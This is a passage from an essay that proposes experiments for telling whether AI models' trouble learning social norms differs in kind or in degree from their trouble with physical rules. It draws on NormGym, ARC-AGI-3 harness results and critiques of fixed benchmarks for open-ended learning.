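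If the model did worse with sanctions than with shocks that carry the same information in the matched version, that would be good evidence for the representational claim. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence against it, because a program that issues a red cross every time is rather like faulty wiring, whereas a real customer may forgive a newcomer or hold a grudge.

### An example with invented numbers

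Suppose researchers run the matched pairs on an older and a newer model. All the success rates below are invented.

| | Physical version | Social version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Newer model, if it lacks social concepts | 80% | 42% | 38 points |
| Newer model, if one capability covers both | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

Write *P* for the success rate in the physical version and *S* for the rate in the social one. The quantity of interest is a difference between differences:

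$$D = (P_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{new}}) - (P_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{old}})$$

For the newer model, *D* is +18 in the first scenario, which favours a difference in kind, and −15 in the second, which favours a difference of degree. If models mainly lack learning on the job, there should be hardly any gap at the start, because both versions require the same memory. Both scores might start at 50% and rise with better memory. The experiment can't test the membership view, because the newcomer has no lasting reputation in either version.

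A value of *D* near zero would be ambiguous. If the scores rise to 80% and 60%, the gap is still 20 points, but the newer model does as well with sanctions as the older one did with shocks. That looks more like a one-generation delay than a permanent barrier. The clearest sign of a difference in kind would be a social score that stops rising for several generations while the physical score keeps rising.

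Whether the gap between the physical and social versions shrinks can also depend on the measure used. Suppose the older model scores 60% on the physical version and 40% on the social one, and the newer model scores 95% and 85%. The gap has halved, from 20 percentage points to 10. But the ratio of the odds of success in the physical version to those in the social version has risen from 2.25 to 3.35, so on that measure the gap has grown. Researchers should choose their measure in advance and use rules hard enough to keep both scores well below 100%.

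To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size *d* by the usual statistical standard, they need about this many independent episodes of each version:

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[P(1-P) + S(1-S)]}{d^2}$$

For a 10-point gap between 55% and 45%, *n* is about 390, or 780 episodes in all. Detecting a 10-point *change* in the gap takes more episodes because all four success rates are uncertain. With rates near 50%, each model needs about 785 episodes per version, or roughly 3,100 in total. Matching helps because a rule that is hard in one version will probably be hard in the other. If the correlation between the two outcomes is 0.5, half as many episodes are enough.

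*NormGym* used 300 test episodes per model, 150 of them in the familiar building. With 150 episodes in each version, researchers could reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more. That estimate is optimistic, because several errands depend on the same final guess about the norm. If the correlation between errands that share a guess is 0.7, three of them provide as much information as 1.25 independent ones.

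### Hidden rules without a society

ARC-AGI-3 is the nearest existing test to the physical half of this design. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a handful of actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must work out both by trial and error. The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural conventions, even the use of green to mean "go". Players may need to recognise that some objects pursue goals, and one game has guards and patrols, but nobody in the games judges the player.

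Scores rose quickly in 2026. The table separates results from two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its moves.

| | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release (March) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The July score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The score therefore rose from 0.50% to 62.7% over time, and the further increase to 99.9% came from running the same model with a different set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not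 the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, wrongly compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up for official scores to keep comparisons fair. A matched-pairs test could use either set-up, as long as it used the same one for both versions.

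In *NormGym*, GPT-5.6 Sol had a lasting record of violations but could otherwise see only the last ten steps. If better memory can nearly triple the same model's score on puzzles without people, its failures on norms may also be partly due to the harness. This is another reason to rerun *NormGym* with a longer memory.

The two benchmarks' scores can't be compared directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24% on *NormGym*, and a preview version scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3, but that doesn't mean it understands communities sixty times better than puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 scores each completed level by how many actions the model took, *a*, compared with a human baseline, *h*:

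$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

On ARC-AGI-3, a model that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. *NormGym* would count each of those runs as a success if the model broke no norm and finished within 100 steps. ARC-AGI-3 counts every exploratory move against the player, while *NormGym* allows 200 steps of practice that don't affect the success rate. A *NormGym* newcomer knows its errand and can watch the residents, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover the goal alone.

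The models' rankings are easier to compare than their scores. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro finish in that order on both benchmarks. This fits the general view, but two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six. Running *NormGym* on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra would be a stronger test. If their norm scores were similar despite their very different puzzle scores, that would be strong evidence that learning norms requires something that solving the puzzles doesn't.

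ARC Prize has made statements that support each side. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the benchmark as testing the same demands that real-world tasks make, such as adaptation and planning under ambiguity. In a later post on Astra, ARC Prize says that the games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. It also acknowledges that, before launch, it wrongly expected models to keep needing more actions than people. With the Provider Adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. That failed prediction is a reason to be cautious about calling today's gap in norm learning permanent.

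### What general ability leaves unexplained

Researchers could also look for a separate social ability in the scores of many models. They would choose models of similar size and release date, and use component analysis to estimate each model's general ability from narrow tests alone. They would then use this estimate to predict the model's score on several social tests, and subtract each prediction from the actual score to get the residual.

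Suppose narrow tests predict that two models will each score 50% on both norm learning and bargaining, but one scores 60% on both and the other scores 40% on both. If models that do better than predicted on norm learning generally also do so on bargaining, the models differ in some social ability that the narrow tests miss. If they are just as likely to do worse than predicted on bargaining, the results give no evidence of such an ability.

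These tests need to account carefully for model size. Kearns found that the general factor in benchmark scores is often just a proxy for size. He instead modeled size as a cause of capabilities, and capabilities as a cause of scores, with some measurement error. In his data, this removed a dominant factor that seemed to reflect size.

Finding enough models is harder, because researchers would need about 29 to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between two sets of residuals. Developers don't release that many comparable frontier models in a few months, and small models can't make up the number because they score close to zero on *NormGym*. A developer could instead train 30 copies of one strong model on different mixtures of data. Even a clear result would leave the main question open, because a separate social ability might still improve with scale. The analysis would also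 miss any weakness that all the models share.

### Moving to another town

A population swap tests whether an agent can change its habits. Researchers create two communities with different conventions that are equally hard to learn. The agent lives in one until its success rate levels off, then moves to the other. They count how many encounters it needs to recover its former success rate, and compare that with how many a fresh copy needs to reach the same rate when it starts in the second community. Half the agents should move in the opposite direction, in case one community is easier.

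Suppose the fresh copy takes 40 encounters to learn the new town's customs. If the agent that moved takes 25, it learned something in the first town about how to learn customs. If it takes 70, its old habits slowed it down. Some agents should get a warning that customs have changed, because an agent that recovers quickly only with a warning can learn new customs but doesn't notice when it needs to.

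The control would be the same swap, but with physical rules instead of customs. An agent that recovers slowly from both kinds of change probably has a general problem with learning on the job. If it adapts quickly to new machines but slowly to new customs, the difficulty is more specifically social. Returning the agent to the first town would show whether it had kept the old customs or overwritten them.

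### Neighbours who react

*NormGym*'s residents follow scripts, so nothing the newcomer does changes how they behave. To find out whether that matters, researchers could compare three sets of partners who all start with the same strategies:

- **Frozen** partners never change.
- **Drifting** partners change, but not because of the agent. They follow a sequence of strategies recorded from partners who were reacting to someone else.
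- **Reacting** partners learn from what this agent does and adapt to it.

The drifting partners are important because reacting partners differ from frozen ones in two ways. They change over time, and they change because of the agent. Without the drifting group, a low score with reacting partners might mean only that the agent can't keep up with change, which could just as well come from the weather. Using recorded strategies also keeps the two groups about equally skilled, so reacting partners aren't simply tougher. These success rates are again invented:

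| | Frozen | Drifting | Reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the agent has trouble with any change | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| If it has trouble with being reacted to | 80% | 75% | 50% |

The first row fits the view that models mainly lack learning on the job. The second would be evidence that socially embedded learning is harder for its own reasons, as it was for the learner whose forecasts changed the price of bread. Repeating the test with larger models would show whether the 25-point drop in the second row disappears with scale.

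### A name that others remember

Testing the membership view requires an experiment in which other people can reward or shun the agent. Three copies of one model interact with the same kind of community for several months, all keeping their memories. The **named** copy keeps one name, so residents can learn to trust or avoid it. The **anonymous** copy gets a new name every week. The **briefed** copy also changes its name, but the experimenters give it the warnings, gossip and corrections that residents offered the named copy.

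Researchers should describe new situations to each copy, such as a late delivery during a festival, ask how the residents would judge them, and check the answers against the residents' own judgements. Profit would be a poor measure, because suppliers give better terms to someone they trust. The copies also need equal numbers of encounters, or a shunned agent might do badly only because it had fewer chances to learn.

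If the named and briefed copies do equally well and the anonymous one does worse, recognition matters only as a source of information. If the named copy still judges better than the briefed one, the membership view gains support. Even then, the researchers would have to rule out the possibility that advice is easier to use when it comes from the person concerned, at the time of the mistake. Testing Collins's version would require at least some of the residents to be people.

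### Can a fixed test measure open-endedness?

Some researchers would reject any such test for open-ended learning, because the experimenter decides beforehand what counts as success. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) makes a strong version of this argument: a fixed benchmark measures how well a system solves problems within one set of concepts and for one purpose, whereas open-ended intelligence means going beyond both. A better test would give a system problems it can't solve with its current concepts and check whether it develops new concepts and purposes from its failures.

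Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue from history that a benchmark can reward only what its designers already know how to value. Around 2000, a method called the support vector machine did better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the time, and researchers turned to it. Once data and hardware had caught up, neural networks became the basis of modern AI. Lotfi and colleagues also think that measuring whether a system is safe or aligned differs in kind from measuring whether it is intelligent, because people have to settle the criteria by deliberation. People would also have to deliberate about the criteria for whether the shop treats its customers fairly.

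Counting novelties isn't enough to distinguish a difference in kind from a difference in degree. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) describes a hypothetical process that trains an agent on an endless series of mazes and keeps enlarging its memory. The process may score highly for novelty, but the agent only ever learns to solve mazes.

Hughes and colleagues reply that the outside observer in their definition makes open-endedness measurable. That observer doesn't need a list of what the system will produce. Their definition also has a version with a time limit, so a year-long test could show that a system was open-ended for that year. No test could show that it will remain so forever, but neither could any other kind of observation.

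Another reply is to change the benchmark as systems change. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) recommends adapting the difficulty, the environment or even the criteria to a system's new abilities. Scores from different years are then no longer comparable. To correct for this, researchers could run the same old model, unchanged, on every new version of the benchmark. If its score falls from 30% to 20%, the new version is harder for that model, and they can take this into account when they judge newer models.

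The argument is strong against using a single fixed score to measure open-endedness, but weaker against the five designs. These test whether an agent can learn from sanctions, adjust to a new town, deal with neighbours who react, and benefit from being known. A new worker in a care home with settled rules has to do much of this too, even though her job need not be open-ended.
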